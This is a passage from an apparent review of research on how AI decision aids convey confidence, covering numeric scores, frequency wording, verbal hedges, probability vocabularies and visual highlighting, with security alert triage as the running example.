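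The benefit also depends on the model. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants answered alone, saw a classifier's advice and then gave a final answer. The classifier was worse than the average person for some participants, about as good for others, and better for the rest. Within each of these groups, some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while the others saw its confidence in every category as a shade from white to dark green, with a legend explaining the scale. Because the display used colours instead of digits, the study is only indirect evidence about showing numbers.

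| Classifier | Effect of the display on the odds of changing the first answer | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | Up 56% | Down 23% |
| About as good | Up 41% | No significant change |
| Better than people | Down 30% | Up 14% |

The display thus raised reliance on the weak classifier and lowered it on the strong one, the opposite of what a designer would want if only overall accuracy mattered. Lower reliance on the strong classifier still went with better decisions, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the display helped people who were sure of their own answer notice when the classifier's confidence was low. They suspect that the weak classifier did harm because its confidence was also the worst calibrated, but the experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration because the two varied together. The display may also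 have encouraged people to change their answers by showing several candidates instead of one.

More recent experiments also show that scores change behaviour. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people eight loan applications to accept or reject. High AI confidence increased reliance on the AI and reduced mental effort. Yet participants ranked information about the AI, including its confidence, as less important to their decisions than the loan details or the explanations. A score may therefore affect people who don't think they are using it.

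Professionals respond similarly. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, on breast ultrasound images with an AI system that was 81% accurate. When the system's confidence scores were low, the clinicians agreed with it less often and took longer over their diagnoses, showing the caution a probability should encourage. When scores were high, their trust rose, but they over-relied on the system and their diagnostic accuracy fell, possibly because they examined the images less closely.

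The small study *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of decision aid in a diabetes meal-planning task, with 18 participants using each. Those who saw the AI's confidence level beside their own became significantly more accurate, although their trust in the system did not rise significantly. Part of the gain may have come from considering the question a third time, because each participant answered alone, then with the AI's suggestion and finally with the added aid.

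Chen and colleagues also tested wrong AI suggestions shown with no explanation or confidence level. Participants changed 94 of 203 initially correct answers to wrong ones. A tool that shows no confidence level can therefore still lead people to abandon correct answers, and errors caused by high confidence scores should be judged against this baseline.

### Track record and stated confidence

Critics of confidence scores can point to evidence that people pay more attention to how often a tool is right than to how confident it is. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), online workers each made 40 predictions, with a model's help, about whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partner again. The experimenters varied the model's confidence, its claimed accuracy and the accuracy that workers observed. Confidence affected how likely workers thought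 the model was to be right, but it had no reliable effect on their willingness to follow it. Claimed and observed accuracy both affected that willingness, and observed accuracy generally had the larger effect.

The size of these effects weakens the objection. In a supplementary analysis, Rechkemmer and Yin measured effect size with η², roughly the share of variation that a factor explains. For workers' belief that the model was right, η² was 0.111 for confidence and 0.016 for claimed accuracy. For their agreement with the model, it was 0.003 for confidence and 0.007 for claimed accuracy. Of the two, only claimed accuracy had a statistically significant effect on agreement, but each explained less than 1% of the variation in it.

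The experiment is also limited as evidence about individual cases because it mainly compared people who had a more confident model with people who had a less confident one. An analyst needs to distinguish a 55% verdict from a 95% verdict by the same tool, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested.

Users can reasonably give weight to a model's track record, since a confidence score is only the model's estimate of itself, but a short record is a poor guide. Rechkemmer and Yin note that their participants may have relied too heavily on accuracy observed over a small number of trials. A model that is right 70% of the time could easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 predictions. Analysts have even less evidence, since they seldom learn whether the alerts they close were attacks. A display could avoid a conflict between the record and the probability by showing them together, as in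 "10% chance of attack; 21 of the last 200 alerts at this level were attacks".

### Percentages and frequencies

People may also fail to use a percentage because they find it hard to interpret. In *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) review research on how systems communicate uncertainty and report that people tend to prefer numbers to symbols and say they can interpret them, but may give too much weight to small differences. The meaning of a percentage also depends on how many answers are possible. With two, 50% means that both are equally likely, but with ten, an answer at 50% may be the clear favourite.

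In the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, the format of the number mattered more than its calibration. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 images as benign or cancerous, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right on 12. Different groups saw no confidence figure, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a calibrated frequency. Participants in the frequency group might read that, in 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign and 51 of those would actually be benign.

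Participants shown frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident, but in both percentage groups switching had no detectable relation to the score. The frequency group also stayed more realistic about its own judgement. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, average self-confidence rose by 13 points in the group with no score and by 10 in the group with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 in the frequency group.

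None of the formats measurably reduced overreliance. Participants who had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer switched to it in 8 of 18 cases with no score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with frequencies. The differences were not statistically significant, and with so few cases the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

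Defenders of probabilities can reply that a frequency is another way to state a probability, so these results are a reason to change the wording rather than remove the number. The wording in this experiment was also odd, because an AI that gave 100 similar images a 72% chance of being benign would normally call all 100 benign, and about 72 of them would be. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler frequency, "N times out of 10", and trust rose and fell with it.

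Neither wording would suit triage without changes. Rounding to tenths turns both 96% and 99% confidence in a benign verdict into "10 times out of 10", although at a cost ratio of 50 to 1 the analyst should check the first alert and close the second. "40 in 1,000 alerts like this are attacks" and "10 in 1,000" would keep the difference visible. Google PAIR's advice against needless precision doesn't apply near the threshold, where a few percentage points can change the decision.

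### Drift in users' own confidence

A confidence score can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped working with it. According to *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), NUS Computing's account of the study, more than 270 participants made income predictions alone, then with an AI that gave its prediction and a confidence score such as 80%, and then alone again. This shift occurred whether the AI acted as an adviser, a peer or the decision-maker.

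For most participants, the drift made their confidence match their accuracy less well. Overconfident people became more overconfident when they worked with a confident AI, although some underconfident people came to judge their ability more realistically.

This is a problem for the argument from calculation, which treats the analyst's judgement as separate evidence. Suppose an analyst would have put the chance of attack at 30%, but sees the tool's 10% and lowers their estimate to 15%. If they treat that lower estimate as confirmation of the tool's, they count part of the tool's opinion twice. The same shift undermines Li and Steyvers's ideal user, who has to compare the AI's confidence with their own.

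The finding is a weaker argument for replacing numbers with words, because participants saw scores and the experiment did not test whether a confident sentence would cause less drift. Interface designers can also limit the drift by asking analysts for their own estimate before revealing the tool's, though this slows triage. They can also give analysts feedback. NUS Computing reports that participants who learned immediately whether each prediction was correct were less susceptible to the drift. In a SOC, that feedback would have to include closed alerts, so the random sample that a team investigates to check the tool's probabilities could also show analysts how good their own estimates are.

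## The case for putting confidence into words

A triage tool that displays a confidence score usually also displays written explanations, as Google's and CrowdStrike's tools do. People judge confidence from phrasing whether or not a number appears beside it, so an explanation conveys some level of confidence even if nobody planned one. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long AI answers, similarly argues that wording matters especially in language models because their users already seek information and make decisions through text.

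### How wording conveys confidence

Linguists contrast hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" with strengtheners, which reinforce a claim ("I'm certain that"). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how people respond to each. They showed 25 participants 106 trivia questions about capital cities so obscure that few people would know them. Participants saw the opening of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", but not its answer, so only the phrase could influence them. For each question, they chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

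| Opening of the reply | Participants who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm 100% certain it's | 96% |
| I'm fairly confident it's | 72% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| It's very likely it's | 56% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

Across all the phrases, participants relied on answers with strengtheners 89% of the time and on answers with hedges about 10% of the time. They relied on answers with no marker, such as "The answer is", 86% of the time, so they treated an answer that expressed no doubt almost as if it expressed certainty.

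A tool that leaves confidence out of its sentences still conveys confidence. If it estimates a 0.6 probability that a server alert is data theft but its explanation reads "This is data theft", the explanation contradicts the estimate. Printing "60%" beside the explanation leaves the analyst to choose between the two. Language models also tend to produce plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 without asking for confidence, only about 5% of the answers contained any marker of confidence.

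The trivia task probably exaggerates the effect of phrasing, because participants had no other information to judge by. An analyst can weigh a confident sentence against the evidence in the alert.

The grammatical subject of a hedge also matters. "I'm not sure" attributes the doubt to the system, while "It's not clear" attributes it to the question. Earlier marketing research found first-person hedges more persuasive than impersonal ones, so in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two in AI answers. They warn that the first person may also strengthen unjustified claims of confidence.

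Length and detail can increase reliance on an answer even when it contains no words that express certainty, such as "definitely". In an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, adding an explanation to an AI's answer increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that gave sources or had self-contradictory explanations. The increased reliance on incorrect answers is a problem for triage tools, whose explanations are supposed to help analysts check verdicts.

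That experiment didn't separate the tone of an explanation from its length. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments to study both, using answers in the style of ChatGPT. The first would vary how confidently an answer is phrased, the second would vary how much it elaborates, and the third would combine confidence with accuracy. Participants would see every version while sensors recorded their physical responses. There are no results yet.

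### Doubt that names its cause

An analyst can learn what to check next from a note about missing login records, but not from "60%". A sentence can also show which part of a verdict is in doubt. For the server alert, a tool might write: "A large amount of data went to an address this server has never contacted. I can't tell whether anyone approved the transfer, because I have no login records." Here the tool reports the transfer and the new address without hedging, and expresses doubt only about approval. "60%" applies to the whole verdict, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the data transfer or its purpose is in doubt.

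Words are also useful when nobody has a trustworthy number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) notes that speakers can rarely compute exact probabilities and that verbal expressions let them approximate their confidence. A figure such as 62% implies precision that the system may lack. CrowdStrike's researchers trained a separate calibrator, but a team without one may have no number reliable enough to report, though it can still report that the login records were missing.

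A statement about missing records is also easy to verify, because the software around the language model logs the data it retrieves. The model can invent a reason for its doubt, so a developer can generate the statement from that log instead. Developers have no comparable way to check "I'm not sure".

Researchers have mostly tested the vaguer kind of sentence. The sentences in the main hedging experiments expressed doubt without giving a cause, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest version of this argument.

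### Hedging and accuracy

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of such hedges, analysing the answers of 404 online workers. Each worker answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one.

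| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Neither group that saw hedges did better than people with no AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

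First-person hedges raised accuracy in the comparison between groups, but not significantly within the group that saw them. People in that group were right 75.7% of the time when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it did not. The gap was similarly small in the group that saw impersonal hedges (70.3% against 69.4%). Kim and colleagues' exploratory breakdown by whether the AI was right helps to explain why the two comparisons differ.

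| Answers seen | Final answer correct when the AI was right | Final answer correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

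Within each group, a hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also led some to reject right ones. In the impersonal group, it raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. Half the answers were wrong, so these effects nearly cancelled out. If the effects were the same for an AI that was right nine times in ten, hedges placed at random would lower accuracy by about 9 points. Hedges that appeared only on wrong answers would not lower accuracy, so the value of hedging depends on whether a model's words match its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that the match is poor for most current models unless developers prompt them carefully.

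The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the impersonal group were right about 33% of the time, the same as those who never saw hedges. The first-person group was right about 44% of the time, which suggests that seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the others. These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations fit it. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

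If that pattern holds in triage, "I'm not sure" would lead analysts to check more verdicts overall, which suits a weak tool. "It's not clear" would lead them to check that particular alert, which suits a strong tool with a few doubtful verdicts.

The hedges came without reasons, so participants had to guess why the system was hedging. Just over half of those who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the system had failed to find or understand an answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear human, explanations that give a user little reason to check anything.

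### The price of sounding unsure

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for people who saw impersonal ones. A company that measures success by satisfaction or repeat use would therefore have a reason to remove first-person hedges, even though they made users most accurate.

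*人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), whose title refers to the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, found a similar split between attitude and behaviour in a Chinese experiment with 547 people. Participants discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. Highly uncertain statements lowered their trust in the information and its source and made the risks seem greater, but also led to longer conversations with more turns. If participants were using the extra questions to check the information, lower trust scores would be a poor reason to remove the expressions of uncertainty.

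People's dislike of doubt also affects models through training, because developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhou and colleagues examined several collections of such choices and found that people chose hedged answers less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on this kind of data, which scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce better ones, gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A team that wants its triage tool to express doubt may have to work against these preferences.

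In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee used the word-guessing game Codenames to compare low, medium and high levels of doubt in an AI's wording. Medium uncertainty did better than the other two on every measure, whether the AI was accurate or not. But if moderate doubt works best regardless of accuracy, the simplest way to get the benefit is to hedge every answer moderately, and then the wording can't help anyone find the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first, especially on difficult tasks.

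### One word, many numbers

The main objection to verbal confidence is that the same word means different probabilities to different people. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how people translate words such as "unlikely" into probabilities. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was, from 0 to 100. The sentences described strangers and everyday events so that participants' own knowledge would not affect their answers. Across the 14 expressions tested, the most common response rose steadily with the confidence of the phrase. Belem and colleagues also note that earlier studies found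 considerable variation between individuals, so two people may assign widely different probabilities to the same phrase even though the group agrees on the order.

Ratings of whole sentences vary even more, partly because some raters were careless. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences written by language models, with five people scoring each sentence from 0 to 100. They used the ratings of workers who had followed the instructions to set an accepted range for each level of confidence, and only 12,762 ratings fell within these ranges. Some of the others were plainly mistakes, such as a score of 100 for a sentence in which the model declined to answer.

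Differences in how people interpret these phrases matter more for some decisions than others. If the threshold for escalating an alert is a 2% chance of attack, even the lowest reading of "possible" is far above it. The harm comes from phrases for very low probabilities. One analyst may take "very unlikely to be an attack" to mean 1% and close the alert, while a colleague takes it to mean 5% and escalates.

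Context also affects how people interpret these words. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. In one study they cite, participants took "possible" to mean a greater chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent. An analyst might likewise take "possible ransomware" to be more probable than "possible adware", even if a tool used both phrases for the same estimate. If the analyst then gives the ransomware extra weight because it would do more damage, its severity is counted twice.

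The meanings of confidence phrases also change between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a version of the trivia task to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair and 30 questions in each of their languages. Participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in everyday Japanese, so a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt there. A company that translated its triage tool word for word could therefore weaken the warnings without changing the estimates behind them.

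AI systems now read some of each other's hedged statements. Belem and colleagues found that 7 of the 10 language models they tested translated uncertainty words into numbers much as people do, but that the models were more influenced than people by whether they treated the statement as true. Asked for headlines about two studies whose conclusions were both "probable", ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, and that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Neither headline kept the original word, though the second is the wiser one to publish. An AI agent that summarises another agent's findings for an analyst could make them sound more or less certain in the same way.

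### Fixed vocabularies

Defenders of expressing confidence in words reply that an organisation can define its terms. US intelligence agencies do this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for analytic writing, which assigns a probability range to each term for likelihood.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
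| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A triage tool could easily break this rule by reporting "high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

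Defining a probability term only helps readers who apply the definition. The directive treats "likely" and "probable" as equivalent, but in Zhou and colleagues' trivia task, 17 of 25 people would rely on "It is likely it's" and only 6 on "It is probable it's". Fewer would rely on "very likely" than on "likely". The sample is small, and relying on an answer isn't the same as assigning it a probability, but a writer who swapped one term for the other, as the directive allows, might change what readers do.

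In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested with 924 people whether showing readers the directive's ranges helps. Without any guidance, 32% of readers' interpretations matched the directive. When the range appeared in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% did. Neither a full table that opened with a click nor a note that appeared on mouseover brought a substantial improvement. Legends can narrow the spread of interpretations, but in this experiment they did so only when readers could not avoid seeing them, and even then about a third of interpretations fell outside the stated range.

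The format that worked includes numbers, so it is weaker support for using words alone. It does support combining the two, with a number for the odds and words for the reason, as in "very unlikely to be an attack (5–20%), but I had no login records".

The directive's ranges also fit triage badly. If the threshold for investigating is 2%, "almost no chance" covers both alerts that an analyst should close and alerts that need investigating, while every other term means the alert needs investigating. A SOC would need its own vocabulary with finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale, such as one phrase for alerts below 2% and another for those from 2% to 5%. Those phrases would be categorical labels, and the SOC would have to check them against outcomes like any other label.

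### Learning what a phrase is worth

Users can also learn what a tool's phrases mean from experience, without a legend. Zhou and colleagues tested this with new groups of 25 people. Each person answered 50 questions and found out after every decision whether it was right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. In one group, Marvin used strengtheners only on correct answers and hedges only on wrong ones. These participants' reliance on answers with strengtheners rose from 94% in the early rounds to 99% later, and their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%. Overall, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

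This is close to the best case for verbal confidence, and it depends on conditions that a SOC rarely offers. The phrases marked the errors perfectly, the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants, and the participants got feedback after every decision, which seldom happens in triage.

In the other groups, the phrases were sometimes misleading. In one, Marvin used strengtheners on five wrong answers during the first 20 questions, then was consistent for the remaining 30. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in the first period and still only 86% in the second. In another group, Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers. Participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. The confident errors also made people slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

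This suggests that early mistakes stated assertively may do more lasting damage to trust in a new triage tool than early excess caution. Ulmer and colleagues describe a similar pattern between people, in which confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong, while trust in those who hedge holds up better.

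## The case for colour, prominence and highlighting

A written explanation of doubt helps only an analyst who reads it. If each explanation takes 15 seconds to read, 400 of them would take 100 minutes. An analyst can notice a red tag or a place at the top of the queue almost at once, before deciding whether to read the explanation. Visual signals can also mark a single doubtful claim, for example by shading only the server alert's claim that nobody approved the transfer.

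The argument about speed is plausible, but none of the experiments below measured whether people notice such signals before they read the text. They provide more evidence on whether marking the doubtful part helps people find errors.

### Visual forms

| Form | How it conveys confidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour band | One colour for each range of estimates | Nearly equal estimates look different if they fall on either side of a cut-off |
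| Position in a ranked list | The most doubtful item comes first | Gives the order but not the size of the gaps |
| Size and weight | Larger or bolder type for firmer claims | Has no fixed scale, and stands out only if most of the text is plain |
| Bar | Length against a fixed scale | Takes up space, so it suits whole answers better than single words |
| Opacity | Deeper shading for greater doubt | Hard to read as a value without a legend |
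| Word highlighting | Shading behind the doubtful words | Needs an estimate for each word and can't mark missing evidence |

A bar is the closest of these to an explicit probability display, because a user can read a rough value from it. Colour is harder to use in a SOC, where red often already means severity. The experiments below tested every form in the table except size and weight.

### How software scores a word

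A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model can record the probability of the token it chose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these records into a score for each word. For a word made of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the uncertainty is

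$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as three tokens, "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.29. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36 for the whole word, or an uncertainty of 0.64, which would make long words look doubtful merely because they have more tokens. Averaging avoids this but can hide a single unlikely token. If a user name has four tokens, three with a probability of 0.99 and one of 0.2, its uncertainty is only 0.34, although the unlikely token could make it the wrong person's name.

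An accurate word can have a low probability because the model may have had several accurate ways to continue. In "the server sent a ... amount of data", it might give "large" 0.4, "significant" 0.3 and "unusual" 0.2. All three could be true, but "large" would get an uncertainty score of 0.6. A model can also give a false word a probability close to 1. The CrowdStrike researchers found this with verdicts that followed written reasoning, so word highlighting would leave the most important word in such an answer unmarked whether it was right or wrong.

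Comparing several answers from the same model doesn't solve this problem. These methods measure uncertainty by how much the answers disagree. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that measured uncertainty is therefore lowest when the model repeats the same false claim every time.

### Choosing which words to mark

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether the choice of estimate matters when the form of highlighting stays the same. Thirty programmers each worked on three short tasks using code from OpenAI's Codex model that contained errors. In one task, the code had no highlights. In another, the interface highlighted the tokens the model had given the lowest probabilities, and in the third, the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

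To estimate likely edits, the researchers had six programmers from an earlier group correct each piece of the same code, then marked any token that at least four of them changed or removed. They set the probability cut-off so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 203 characters for likely edits and 205 for low probabilities.

The two methods marked very different parts of the code. In one task, the only fault the automatic tests could catch was an extra "0". The edit method marked only that character, while the probability method marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". These words begin a new step in a program, where the model could continue in many ways.

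| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, capped at 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | Not applicable | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The clearest effect was on what people edited. They kept 35% of the tokens marked by the edit method, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was marked. They kept 74% of the tokens marked by the probability method, compared with 77% when nothing was marked. Highlighting therefore had little effect unless it marked something that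 a programmer found worth changing.

The edit estimates were a best case because they came from corrections to the same code that participants received. A product would need a model that predicts edits to new code, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that such a model would learn nothing about errors that programmers routinely miss. A SOC could build a similar model from the claims that analysts correct in the tool's explanations, but it would learn nothing about errors that analysts routinely miss.

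### Colour on checkable facts

Token probabilities did help in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, participants used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine to choose between two cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. In the last task, the AI tool tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. The wrong figure was implausibly small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked the tool about it again.

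In the second experiment, 120 people used a version that coloured the measurements in some answers. Measurements with a token probability of 50% or less were red, and one group also saw those with a higher probability in green. For a figure such as 47.2, the software used only the probability of "47". The first two tasks were routine. In the third, the tool's first answer often contained an error.

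| Group | Right choice in the third task |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red for low confidence | 53% |
| Red for low and green for high confidence | 58% |

People did significantly better with either coloured version than with plain text, mainly because they asked the tool again. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up in the third task, compared with 2 of 19 without. Even so, a little over half of the people who saw colours chose correctly, and guessing would have been right half the time.

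Two features of the task favoured the colours. The answer depended on a few measurements, and there are fewer ways to word a measurement than a description, so a low probability is more likely to mean doubt about the fact. The researchers also gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one in the third task, so its correct figures were mostly high-confidence and its errors mostly low-confidence. The colours therefore separated right from wrong far better than they would in ordinary use.

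In a triage tool, the closest equivalents to these measurements are addresses, times and user names. Software can compare these directly with the alert record, which is a better check than the model's probability for the word. It is harder to judge what the facts mean, such as whether a transfer was theft or a backup, and token probabilities are a weaker guide for that.

### Bars, diagrams and marked words

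Villavicencio and colleagues compared three visual ways of showing uncertainty with each other and with plain text. Their analysis covered 192 people with no medical occupation. Each person faced eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. Only the display of uncertainty differed between the four groups of 48.

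One group saw a bar for the whole answer, based on a percentage the model gave when asked. Another saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty, also reported by the model. The last group saw the word scores described above as red shading that deepened with uncertainty. They could hover over a word to see its value and set a threshold for which words to shade.

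| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on single words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the shaded words significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, and no display significantly changed accuracy. Shading raised agreement by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, and because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out. If the same effect held for a tool that was right nine times in ten, accuracy would rise by about five points, but people would still accept more of its wrong answers.

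The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. However, people with the diagram searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and only 16% when it was right, a difference that did not appear with the shaded words or with no display. Most of the searches they skipped were therefore probably on correct answers. This more selective searching did not make their answers more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard for lay people to settle with a quick search.

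The diagram and the bar also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 out of 5 without a display to 3.96 with the diagram and 4.09 with the bar. People shown the shaded words agreed with the AI more often but stayed about as sure of their own answers. Some participants described the shading as a guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

Each display used its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the form of the display or the estimate caused these differences. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and visual display. They also did not try to select good estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current models provide. The shaded words may have failed to improve accuracy because the shading often marked correct text, as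 the probability highlights on code did.

People agreed with right answers more often when words were shaded than when they were not, so shading did not lead people to reject correct answers. The bar may have done so, since agreement with right answers was six points lower than with no display, but it had no significant effect on agreement overall. In the car experiment, people did equally well on the routine tasks with and without colours, though those with colours did some extra checking. In the second task, where the tool's answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 people with colours asked a follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. Hedging, by contrast, led some people to abandon right answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

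### Marks in a long answer

People rarely have time to check every highlight in a long answer, so they have to choose which to check first. *U-Lens* tested a display that highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as tensions between statements, such as two dates that don't fit together. A list beside the text puts the most doubtful items first, and clicking on one opens a note on what might be wrong and how to check it.

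The system gives each item a score equal to one minus the predicted chance that it is supported, rather than showing raw token probabilities. To make that prediction, its developers collected 7,059 pieces of text from 150 model answers, had a language model with web search judge whether each was supported, and trained a simple statistical model to predict that judgement from the token probabilities and related signals. The system scores tensions between statements separately, and a high tension score does not mean that either statement is false.

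Eighteen regular users of language models each reviewed two answers of similar difficulty, one with this system and one with a plain label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. They could check only five items in each answer before handing it to an imaginary teammate. The labels and most of the marks used the same predictive model, so this study mainly compared forms of presentation, whereas the code experiment compared different estimates shown in the same form.

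| Outcome | Sentence labels | Ranked and highlighted items |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements about the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and time were significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. The benefit can't be credited to colour and ranking alone because the system also explained each doubt and suggested a way to check it. The researchers also excluded answers that were nearly flawless or full of errors. If a triage tool's verdicts are mostly right, more of its marks will fall on correct text.

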